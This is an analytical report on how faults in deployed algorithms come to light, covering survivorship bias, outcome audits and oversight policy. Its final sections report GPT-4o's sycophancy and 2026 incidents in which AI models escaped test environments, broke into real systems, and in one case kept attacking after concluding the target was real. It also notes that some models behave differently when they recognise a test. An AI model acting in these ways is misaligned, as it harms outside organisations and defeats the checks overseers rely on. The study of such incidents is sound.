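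Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, drawn from research articles, conversations with experts and three incident databases. When several cases were alike, they picked the ones with the most public documentation so that they could reconstruct what had happened. This is a sensible way to study how campaigns unfold, but it can't show how common campaigns are. It also misses any fault that a company found and fixed before anyone complained, because no campaign followed. Owners chose to end most of the 24 abandoned algorithms, but few explained why, and the researchers suspect that some had unstated reasons such as financial forecasts.

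### Who tells the public

The closest thing to a count of discovery routes is in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025). Its researchers took 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 out of a public repository and recorded who had first revealed each one:

| Who revealed the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and other members of the public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
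| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers, fact-checkers and campaign groups | 22 | 11% |
| Organisations that made or used the system, or held its data | 13 | 6% |
| Whistleblowers and ethical hackers | 5 | 2% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some incidents had several sources.

Most of these incidents are unlike the faults in hospitals, courts and welfare offices. In 78 of them, someone had used AI to make fake or non-consensual content. A deepfake victim doesn't have to discover that an algorithm is inaccurate. Only 20 incidents involved an AI system that gave false results or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. The researchers acknowledge that their data underrepresent incidents known only inside organisations.

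The first person to disclose a fault publicly may not have been the first to know about it. A tally based on public disclosures would list claimants or the Ombudsman as the discoverers of Robodebt's fault, although officials already had evidence of it.

Companies rarely announce their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with US-listed companies' filings to investors. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%. But US law requires them to tell investors only about risks that matter financially, and one bad output from a search engine has little financial effect on a company the size of Alphabet. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often companies disclose incidents than of how often they detect them.

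Some faults are easy for users to see. Shen and colleagues describe travellers who investigated Booking.com after its hotel ratings failed to match their expectations, and a programmer who noticed that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. The researchers collected such cases to show that users can find faults that formal audits miss, and did not try to count how often this happens. Several of the users, including the programmer and academics who came across problems in a search engine, in online advertising or on Twitter, were unusually well placed to notice a fault. All these users could see the system's output, which a welfare claimant often cannot.

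Companies have started to ask users for this kind of help. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had all involved users in testing AI products. The practitioners wanted users to find problems their teams would miss, and they wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside their companies. When a fault is found this way, it is hard to say whether an insider or an outsider discovered it.

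In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues asked which audits led to change. They reviewed 341 academic papers and examples from six other fields, including law firms, consultancies and government, and judged that audits by journalists had the most impact. One journalistic investigation led to the abolition of an algorithm that had favoured rich patients in cities when allocating donated livers.

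That judgement is based on two news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, which the researchers chose for their prominence. The impact of journalism is also usually well documented, while companies rarely publish their internal auditors' work. An internal auditor who stopped a harmful product before its launch would have a large impact, but probably nobody outside the company would hear about it.

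### Faults that never become public

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from only the ones that became visible. The error can be large. Suppose, for example, that people detect 100 faults in deployed algorithms. Developers catch 60 of them with explanation methods, and 2% of those become public, or 1.2 on average. Outsiders catch the other 40, and half of those become public, or 20. Outsiders then account for about 94% of the known cases, although they found only 40% of the faults.

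More generally, if outsiders find O faults and insiders find I, and the chances of a fault becoming public are p for an outsider's discovery and q for an insider's, then the ratio of outsiders' to insiders' discoveries in the public record is

(O × p)/(I × q) = O/I × p/q.

In the example, O/I is 0.67 and p/q is 25, so the public ratio is about 17 to 1. Dividing the public ratio by p/q would recover the true ratio, but nobody knows p/q.

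The result is very sensitive to that number. In the study of 202 incidents, 188 had a stated source, and the organisations responsible for the system or its data helped to reveal 13 of these. The estimates here assume that whoever revealed an incident also discovered it. If outsiders' discoveries were 25 times as likely as insiders' to become public, insiders would have made about 65% of all discoveries. If they were only five times as likely, insiders would have made 27%.

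There are good reasons to think p/q is well above 1. The people who run the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI harms, once hoped that companies would share their own records, but after eight years this has mostly not happened. They note that a record of harms is closely related to legal liability. Some of the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed also mentioned worries about publicity and legal risk.

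So the small number of known discoveries by explanation methods is compatible with a large number of unknown ones. It doesn't follow that the unknown ones exist. Three very different invented worlds would produce the same public record:

| | Faults found with explanation methods | Faults found by internal outcome checks | Faults found by outsiders | Outsiders' share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
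| World A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 94% |
| World B | 0 | 60 | 40 | 94% |
| World C | 3 | 3 | 94 | 94% |

In worlds A and B, 2% of insiders' discoveries and half of outsiders' become public. In world C, half of all discoveries do. Someone who thinks the real world resembles A needs evidence from outside the public record.

Organizations can keep internal outcome checks secret as easily as explanations. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients, gets poor results and stops using it has little reason to publish. The early check of Optum's scores at Partners HealthCare, for example, seems to have become public only when Vogeli spoke to a newspaper about the 2019 study.

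Every collection described here also leaves out faults that nobody has detected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one AI agent system, acknowledges that it covers only failures that "stopped being silent".

### What insiders' records contain

A few studies have used internal records, which are much less affected by publicity. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's incident database, covering June 2020 to February 2024. Automated monitors caught 61.7% of the incidents in generative AI services, and people such as engineers and customers reported the other 38.3%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to how new the AI services were, since almost half were still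 in development or preview.

These figures confirm that companies catch a great many problems that the public never hears about. But the monitors caught them by measuring things like failure rates and response times, not by explaining models. Most of the incidents were also unlike the faults in this field's famous cases. Among the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely, about 86% were slow performance or failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% were invalid model outputs, which were often reported by users.

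*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) set off no alert, and that people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. This share is higher than Microsoft's, as one would expect if failures that monitors miss are more likely to become public. But the two sets of incidents differ in so many ways that the comparison is only weak evidence for that explanation.

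Inquiries, leaks and records requests have also made some organisations' internal files public, and these cases provide some of the only direct evidence of how insiders find faults. The internal checks on Robodebt, the UK police's face-matching software and UWV's fines relied on legal advice or on comparing results, and none appears to have involved an explanation method. The cases are few, and they became public because the organisations had failed to act, so they may not be typical of faults that insiders fix.

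### How often anyone tried an explanation method

The famous cases offered few opportunities to try an explanation method. Robodebt, MiDAS, the UK exam grading algorithm and the care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas were all rules that people could read directly, and Broward County and the Dutch tax office began using their models years before LIME and SHAP existed.

Outsiders also usually could not run the model, which SHAP requires. The clearest exception is Rotterdam, where the reporters had everything they needed to use SHAP but chose simpler tests.

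It is unclear whether staff at Optum, Northpointe or the face recognition companies ever ran an attribution method on their products. Some companies do use such tools. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others that found that AI practitioners often trust explainability toolkits too much and misuse them.

The famous cases are much weaker evidence about explanation methods than the experiments with planted faults, because they contain perhaps one or two documented attempts to use such a method, such as Epic's display of inputs. If a method reveals half of the faults on which someone tries it, the chance that every attempt fails is 25% for two independent attempts but only 0.1% for ten.

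### Estimating the hidden part

Incident databases give an incomplete count because an incident enters one only if somebody notices it and submits it, usually after a journalist has covered it. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the database's entries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats database totals as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the AI Incident Database's main fields, which cover the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but not who detected the fault or how.

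Public registers would help by listing the systems in use, including those that nobody has complained about. Redden and colleagues note that without registers it is difficult to identify patterns with certainty. An auditor could draw a random sample from a register, even though it does not list faults. Suppose a country registers 1,000 systems, and auditors test a random 100 and find serious faults in 20. This would suggest that about 200 of the registered systems have serious faults. If the public already knew about only two of the 20, then about 90% of the faulty systems would be unknown. These estimates would be rough because the numbers are small, and they would miss any fault that the auditors' tests could not detect.

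Mandatory reporting could reveal discoveries that companies now keep to themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If the reporting forms asked how the company had found the problem, the authorities could publish totals by method of detection without naming anyone.

Even then, a fault that a developer caught before it hurt anyone might not count as a serious incident, and successes of explanation methods would most likely be among these cases. Other industries collect reports of such near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds no widely adopted system for AI. A duty to report also would not reveal incidents that companies cannot detect, and the paper warns that there may be some, especially among those whose effects are spread thinly over many people.

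In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, and that the expected detectors, such as auditors and the securities regulator, did less. This resembles the pattern for faults in algorithms, and the evidence has the same weakness, because the sample contains only frauds that somebody caught.

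In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three researchers estimated how many frauds go undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts came under much closer scrutiny. Suppose (with invented numbers) that frauds then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and at 1% of other companies. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than the others, ordinary scrutiny caught only a third as many frauds as close scrutiny would have. The researchers' actual estimate was also about a third. Since even close scrutiny misses some frauds, the true share normally detected is probably lower.

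A similar study of algorithms would need an event that exposed many systems to scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as the collapse of a large vendor. The Dutch government's 2020 review of nationality data across its social security system came fairly close, because it covered systems that nobody had complained about. But it looked for only one kind of fault, which reviewers could find by checking which data a system used.

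## What outcome audits cannot see

Outcome audits, like the one that exposed the bias in Optum's algorithm, also detect only some kinds of fault. The auditor needs a recorded outcome that can be defended as the right one, enough cases, and results that arrive soon enough to matter. To find errors that affect groups unequally, the auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group. At least one of these is often missing.

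### Choosing what counts as the outcome

US hospitals define sepsis in several ways, and the choice of definition can change how good a model looks. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which had trained it on their own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). They compared the same scores against each of three definitions. The last two columns use a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

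| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 for a sepsis model even if a critic correctly reported that 94% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Both measures have legitimate uses, so an auditor can't look up which one is correct.

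The choice of patients also affects the AUC. About two thirds of these encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. A model can raise its AUC by giving low scores to people who are obviously not very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, not 0.89. It also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test.

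Auditors can also count either patients or individual scores. Tuttle and colleagues got a much higher AUC by counting patients, partly because of how that method chooses each patient's score. It takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, ignoring earlier false alarms, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. But patients without sepsis stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

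Tuttle and colleagues then simulated a common practice, in which an alert silences further alerts about the same patient for some hours. The AUC for single scores dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which silences the later alert that would have been useful. Dutta and colleagues also measured the AUC for single scores with an eight-hour window and got 0.84, but their hospitals had retrained the model on local patients and Tuttle's had not.

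Tuttle and colleagues' record of who had sepsis also depended on doctors, because a patient counted only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged someone whose sepsis no doctor suspected, the audit would count that as a false alarm. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't establish whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased records. It suggests comparing the records with other health outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests, or running a dedicated experiment.

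### Outcomes recorded only for some people

In many systems an earlier decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Take two groups of 10,000 benefit claimants who cheat equally often, and an agency that investigates one group four times as much as the other. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
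| Actual frauds (5%) | 500 | 500 |
| Claimants investigated at random | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recorded frauds | 100 | 25 |
| Recorded frauds as a share of all claimants | 1% | 0.25% |
| Recorded frauds as a share of those investigated | 5% | 5% |

If the agency treats everyone it hasn't investigated as honest, it will conclude that group A cheats four times as often as group B. If it then divides next year's 2,500 investigations in proportion to the recorded frauds, it will again check 2,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, and get the same result. This could continue for years without the agency recording anything that contradicts its conclusion.

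Here an auditor can correct the mistake by dividing by the number of people investigated, but only because the agency picked them at random. If it had investigated people in group B only after a tip-off, it might have found fraud in 15% of those 500 cases. Group B would then look three times as dishonest as group A, even though the true rates would still be equal. Rotterdam's welfare model was trained on selected cases of this kind.

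Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court cannot learn whether he would have missed a hearing. D'Amour (2025) gives an example from lending in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, based on his work advising a small-loan company as a student. When a model rejected someone the company's loan officers had approved, he could check whether that borrower had repaid, but when it recommended someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to check.

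D'Amour points out that a lender can see which loans go bad, which mostly costs the lender itself, but not which applicants it harmed by wrongly refusing them. A lender that audits itself will therefore find it easiest to measure the mistakes that lose it money. In fraud checks, the errors that harm individuals are the visible ones, because the agency learns which of the people it investigated were honest but not how many frauds it missed.

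### Partial remedies

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 miss a hearing. To test an algorithm, an auditor takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 with the highest risk scores. If 84 of the remaining 700 missed a hearing, the algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge did, with 21 fewer missed hearings. The auditor knows what happened to all 700 because the lenient judge released them. But the method assumes that the algorithm would also have detained the 100 people the lenient judge detained.

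*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the same kind of variation to train models as well as test them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, apply it to bail in New York City. If one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would be close to the true average. No judge was that lenient, so the researchers extended the trend among the most lenient ones. If judges who release 80% of defendants see misconduct in 20% of those cases, and judges who release 90% see it in 23%, a straight line suggests about 26% if everyone went free. (These figures are invented.)

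With this correction, they found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. This test is close to the one ProPublica applied to COMPAS, but it also covers people who stayed in jail and so had no chance to be rearrested.

The method needs many decision-makers and near-random assignment of cases. *Multi Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* adds that judges may differ in what they pay attention to as well as in how strict they are. Two judges with the same release rate can then release quite different people, which is a problem for methods that rank judges from strict to lenient. Arnold and colleagues say their method does not need such a ranking. But if an agency replaces its clerks with one algorithm and one threshold, it no longer has lenient decision-makers whose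 cases the method could use.

Another approach is to give officials the algorithm's advice in a random selection of cases. D'Amour describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who proved that such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves or worsens the officials' accuracy, even with outcomes missing. For an algorithm that would decide alone, they could only prove upper and lower limits on how its accuracy differs from the officials'. Say a model would approve 120 of 1,000 loan applicants whom officers refused. Counting only these cases, the model's error rate is 12 percentage points higher than the officers' if all 120 would have defaulted, and 12 points lower if all 120 would have repaid.

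*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers under stronger assumptions. Everyone must have had some chance of selection, and among people with the same recorded data, selection must be unrelated to the outcome. The second assumption fails if a judge noticed something in the courtroom that nobody wrote down.

Random checks avoid most of these assumptions. Rotterdam's random checks provided the baseline that showed how weak its model was. But they are expensive and imprecise. If an agency checks 500 people at random and finds 25 frauds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, and the agency has investigated 475 honest people. A court could hardly justify releasing dangerous defendants at random to collect data. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) weighs the losses incurred while learning against the later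 benefits. In the simplest case it considers, the best policy uses a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. A lender following this policy would approve more of the doubtful loans at first, because each approved loan shows whether the borrower repays.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if it leads staff to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients who would all develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents 60 of the cases. The hospital records 40 cases, so the model's positive predictive value (PPV) appears to be 40%. A much worse model, which flags 100 patients of whom only 40 would develop sepsis without treatment, gets the same PPV if staff ignore its warnings. Retraining the better model on these records would also make it underestimate the risk to similar patients if they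 were left untreated, just as the pneumonia model did when it gave asthma patients a low risk of death.

Alerts can also increase the number of recorded diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell 44% after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. They warn that staff may have become more alert to sepsis and diagnosed more mild cases. If a hospital has 100 severe cases and 20 deaths, its death rate is 20%. If staff then diagnose 50 mild cases that they used to overlook, the rate falls to 13% even though no lives were saved.

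Both 2026 studies avoided this by running the model silently. The software scored patients every 15 minutes and stored the results, but clinicians never saw them. Silent running measures prediction well, but finding out whether alerts help patients requires a randomised trial like the one at MetroHealth. An auditor who arrives after staff have been acting on the scores for years usually has neither kind of data.

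### Rare and delayed harms

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary audit. If an algorithm fails badly in one case in 10,000, the chance that an auditor sees at least one failure among n cases is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| Cases checked | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

Tuttle and colleagues' 31,951 hospital stays would therefore be just about enough to see one such failure, if somebody recognised it. Measuring the failure rate to within about half its value takes around 15 failures, or 150,000 cases. An auditor comparing two groups needs about 235,000 people in each, more than Dutta and colleagues had in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is one in 10,000 for one group and two in 10,000 for the other, at the usual 5% significance level.

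Even common errors can be hard to compare in small groups. Tuttle and colleagues' data included 77 hospital stays in which a Black patient developed sepsis, and the model caught the sepsis in 46 of them, or 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 49% to 71%. The model caught 63% of cases in white patients, so the two rates look similar, but a gap of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

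Samples of this size are large enough to detect only a very large difference. The model caught 19 of 54 cases (35%) in patients under 34, compared with 59% in those aged 34 to 69. The AUC did not reflect this gap, at 0.87 for the younger group and 0.86 for the older one. Younger patients with sepsis mostly ranked above young patients without it, but most of their scores still fell below the threshold.

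A confidence interval can be narrow even when there is very little data, as an extreme result in Dutta and colleagues' paper shows. Among 1,397 obstetric patients admitted to the hospitals, there was one case of sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.04 by one definition (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05) and 0.80 by the other (0.78 to 0.81). With a single case, the AUC is the share of other patients who scored lower. Resampling those other patients hardly changes that share, so the interval is narrow, but it doesn't show how the model would score the next patient with sepsis.

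Outcomes can also become known too late to be much use. ProPublica had to wait two years to learn whether defendants were arrested again, and a company that updates its product every year can reply that any such audit tested an old version. For the 2020 exam grades, no outcome ever became available.

### Data on groups

An auditor can compare errors between groups only if someone knows who belongs to each group, and privacy law often restricts the most relevant data. European law generally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. The Dutch tax office needs such data to check its selection software for discrimination, but it has misused data on nationality.

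In September 2026 the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry in a letter that the tax office may use special-category data to test whether its automated tools select some groups disproportionately often, and to find out why (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*). The tax office may use only data that it already holds lawfully, and only where strictly necessary. The authority called this a temporary solution while the tax office looks for a permanent one, possibly through experimental legislation. It gave no general ruling for other organisations.

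The letter permits the tests but does not explain how to correct any discrimination they reveal. It forbids the tax office to do so simply by adding the sensitive characteristic to the selection tool. It also notes that a correction can make a tool less accurate.

This compromise is sensible but narrow. It would not have helped the student-finance agency DUO, which held no data on its students' backgrounds. The authority also had reasons for caution. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November the authority found the tax office failing on ten of twelve privacy requirements. In some systems too many employees had access to personal data, and the office did not keep adequate logs of who looked at what. It was also doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection.

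### From deployment to public proof

Some faults do not show up in outcome data. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). An outcome audit could have measured how many of them needed it, but would not have shown that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported this among other serious flaws in May 2025.

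The table compares this system with the earlier cases. It leaves out DUO's profile because its starting date is uncertain, and several of the other dates are approximate.

| System | In use | Public proof | Delay | Who could notice an error, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | August 2020 | August 2020 | Same day | Pupils, at once |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | October 2016 | 9 months | Patients, at once |
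| Commercial face classifiers | By May 2017 | February 2018 | At least 9 months | Anyone with test photos, at once |
| UK police face search | By September 2024 | December 2025 | At least 15 months | Police, after further enquiries |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | April 2017 | 21 months | Claimants, when the bill came |
| Dutch help for parents | 2022 | May 2025 | About 3 years | Staff and auditors |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | December 2016 | About 3 years | Claimants, when they learned of the accusation |
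| Epic's sepsis model | 2017 | June 2021 | About 4 years | Hospitals, within days |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | 2017 | 2021 | About 4 years | The city, after an investigation |
| Idaho care budgets | About 2012 | 2016 | About 4 years | Recipients, at once |
| Optum's algorithm | By 2015 | October 2019 | At least 4 years | Hospitals, after a year |
| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | About 6 years | Hardly anyone |
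| Dutch childcare risk model | 2013 | July 2020 | About 7 years | Officials with the scorecard |
| COMPAS in Broward County | 2008 | May 2016 | About 8 years | The county, after one or two years |

The median delay was 21 months in the five cases where the people affected could see for themselves that something looked wrong (the exam grades, Arkansas, Robodebt, MiDAS and Idaho). Excluding the face classifiers, which anyone could test, the median for the other eight was at least four years.

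Faults that produced visible errors seem to have been discovered sooner, though the groups overlap and the sample contains only faults that somebody found. Most of the systems with visible errors were also simple rules, which may have been easier to prove wrong. How soon outcomes are known seems to matter less. Hospitals could find out within days whether a patient had developed sepsis, yet four years passed before the Michigan study, because patients could not see the scores and the hospitals that could check them did not publish.

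Late proof may describe a practice the organisation has already stopped. The Dutch authority's report of July 2020 found discrimination between January 2014 and May 2018, according to Computable. Early proof may not end a practice quickly either. The Australian government kept averaging incomes for two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. In December 2026 the Dutch benefits office was still using its algorithm for finding parents in trouble, which it had not entered in the public register.

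## What the record implies for overseeing AI

Since neither outcome audits nor explanation methods detect every fault, people who have studied deployed algorithms disagree about what regulators should require. Some want better testing, some want simpler models, and others want more outside auditors or more access for them. The old cases have less clear implications for general-purpose AI systems, which can act on their own and sometimes behave differently when tested.

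### Test the model, or be able to read it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that regulators should require rigorous validation rather than explanations. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not whether the model used that part for a good reason, and doctors tend to assume it did.

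In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London compares models to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while many treatments backed by convincing theories turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore trusts careful testing more than explanations.

The usual reply is that a test is only as good as its outcome measure. Optum's algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs. A drug trial also assigns treatments at random and measures something patients care about, which most validation studies of algorithms do not. London's comparison of algorithms to drugs therefore supports running randomised trials more than it supports relying on an AUC.

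Rudin would rather avoid the choice by using models people can read. Her paper criticising explanations of black boxes includes a rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require vendors to report how well readable models do at the same task.

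Under a rule like that, a prisoner could check his own score. But Robodebt, MiDAS and Epic's first sepsis model were readable, and their faults still lasted for years. A readable model only helps if someone with a reason to object gets to read it. No one knows how to write a short list of rules that can generate conversation or software, so the proposal does not yet extend to language models.

### Outside auditors and what they need to see

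*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) objects that most laws and proposals on algorithmic auditing rely on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. Such auditors have more reason to examine what worries the company's customers and regulators than what worries the people an algorithm affects. Companies can also suppress or misuse the results. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology", which did not address whether it had collected its photos lawfully.

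Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. All of these systems gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outside auditors of AI usually can't do. Raji and colleagues want lawmakers to settle how auditors choose their targets, who selects and pays the auditors, what access and legal protection they get, which standards they apply, and what has to happen after they report. Incident reports would help auditors choose targets, as complaints often do for public inspectors in other fields, who have limited staff.

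Birhane and colleagues found that only some outside audits lead to a recall, a redesign or a new rule, and they warn that companies can retaliate against outsiders who have no legal protection. The Australian Ombudsman had legal powers, but still produced a report that helped Robodebt continue for two more years.

Casper and colleagues are more concerned with how much access auditors have. An auditor who has a model's weights can search for inputs that make it misbehave far more efficiently than by guessing. She can also retrain the model slightly to check for abilities it does not normally display. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through restricted interfaces or on the company's premises.

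*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that testing outputs carries less of this risk, and that such tests capture how the actual system behaves. This second point is a good argument for testing a sepsis model, which gives the same score whether or not it is being audited. It is a weaker argument for testing a model that can recognise a test, because that model may behave differently during one.

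### The argument from past faults

The old cases suggest an argument about AI safety that goes further than Ghassemi or London did:

1. People discovered most of the documented faults from outcomes, documents and contested decisions, and almost none with explanation methods.
2. The documented faults are a fair guide to which methods work.
3. Faults in future AI systems will also have effects that people can see, see in time, and afford to let happen once.
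4. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, uses money and staff that could go to outcome checks.
5. Developers and governments should therefore move effort from interpretability to outcome checks.

Survivorship bias makes the second claim doubtful. The fourth is partly true because a company's researchers can't do everything, but a hospital that follows up its patients doesn't compete with a laboratory that studies neural networks. The third is the weakest. Nobody can check it for systems that don't exist yet, but several recent faults in language models provide some evidence.

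### A flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's checks missed the fault.

The update did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who tried it for OpenAI also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test and trial results were favourable. It watched early use and users' feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

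OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval was a proxy for helpfulness, much as cost was for illness at Optum, and it was an imperfect one because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial with users also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and preferences, so it was likely to share the flaw it was meant to detect.

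This case supports the argument from past faults fairly well. The effects were visible within days, OpenAI could reverse the update, and, by its account, the fault was discovered without interpretability tools. However, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be dangerous for people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or had mental health problems.

### Models that entered real systems

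In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. These tests are usually "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

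That disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three break-ins by the next day. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another continued its attack in four runs even after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

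The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs picked at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

Anthropic's search also missed a set of runs with internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and the review turned up nothing else as serious.

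The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a separate case in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

| Fault | When it happened | When someone noticed | Discovery route |
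|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Use by the public |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | The victim's security monitoring |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Developer's search of old transcripts |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | August 2026 | Search of transcripts collected for an outside evaluator |
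| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | By August 2026 | By August 2026 | Testing by a government body |

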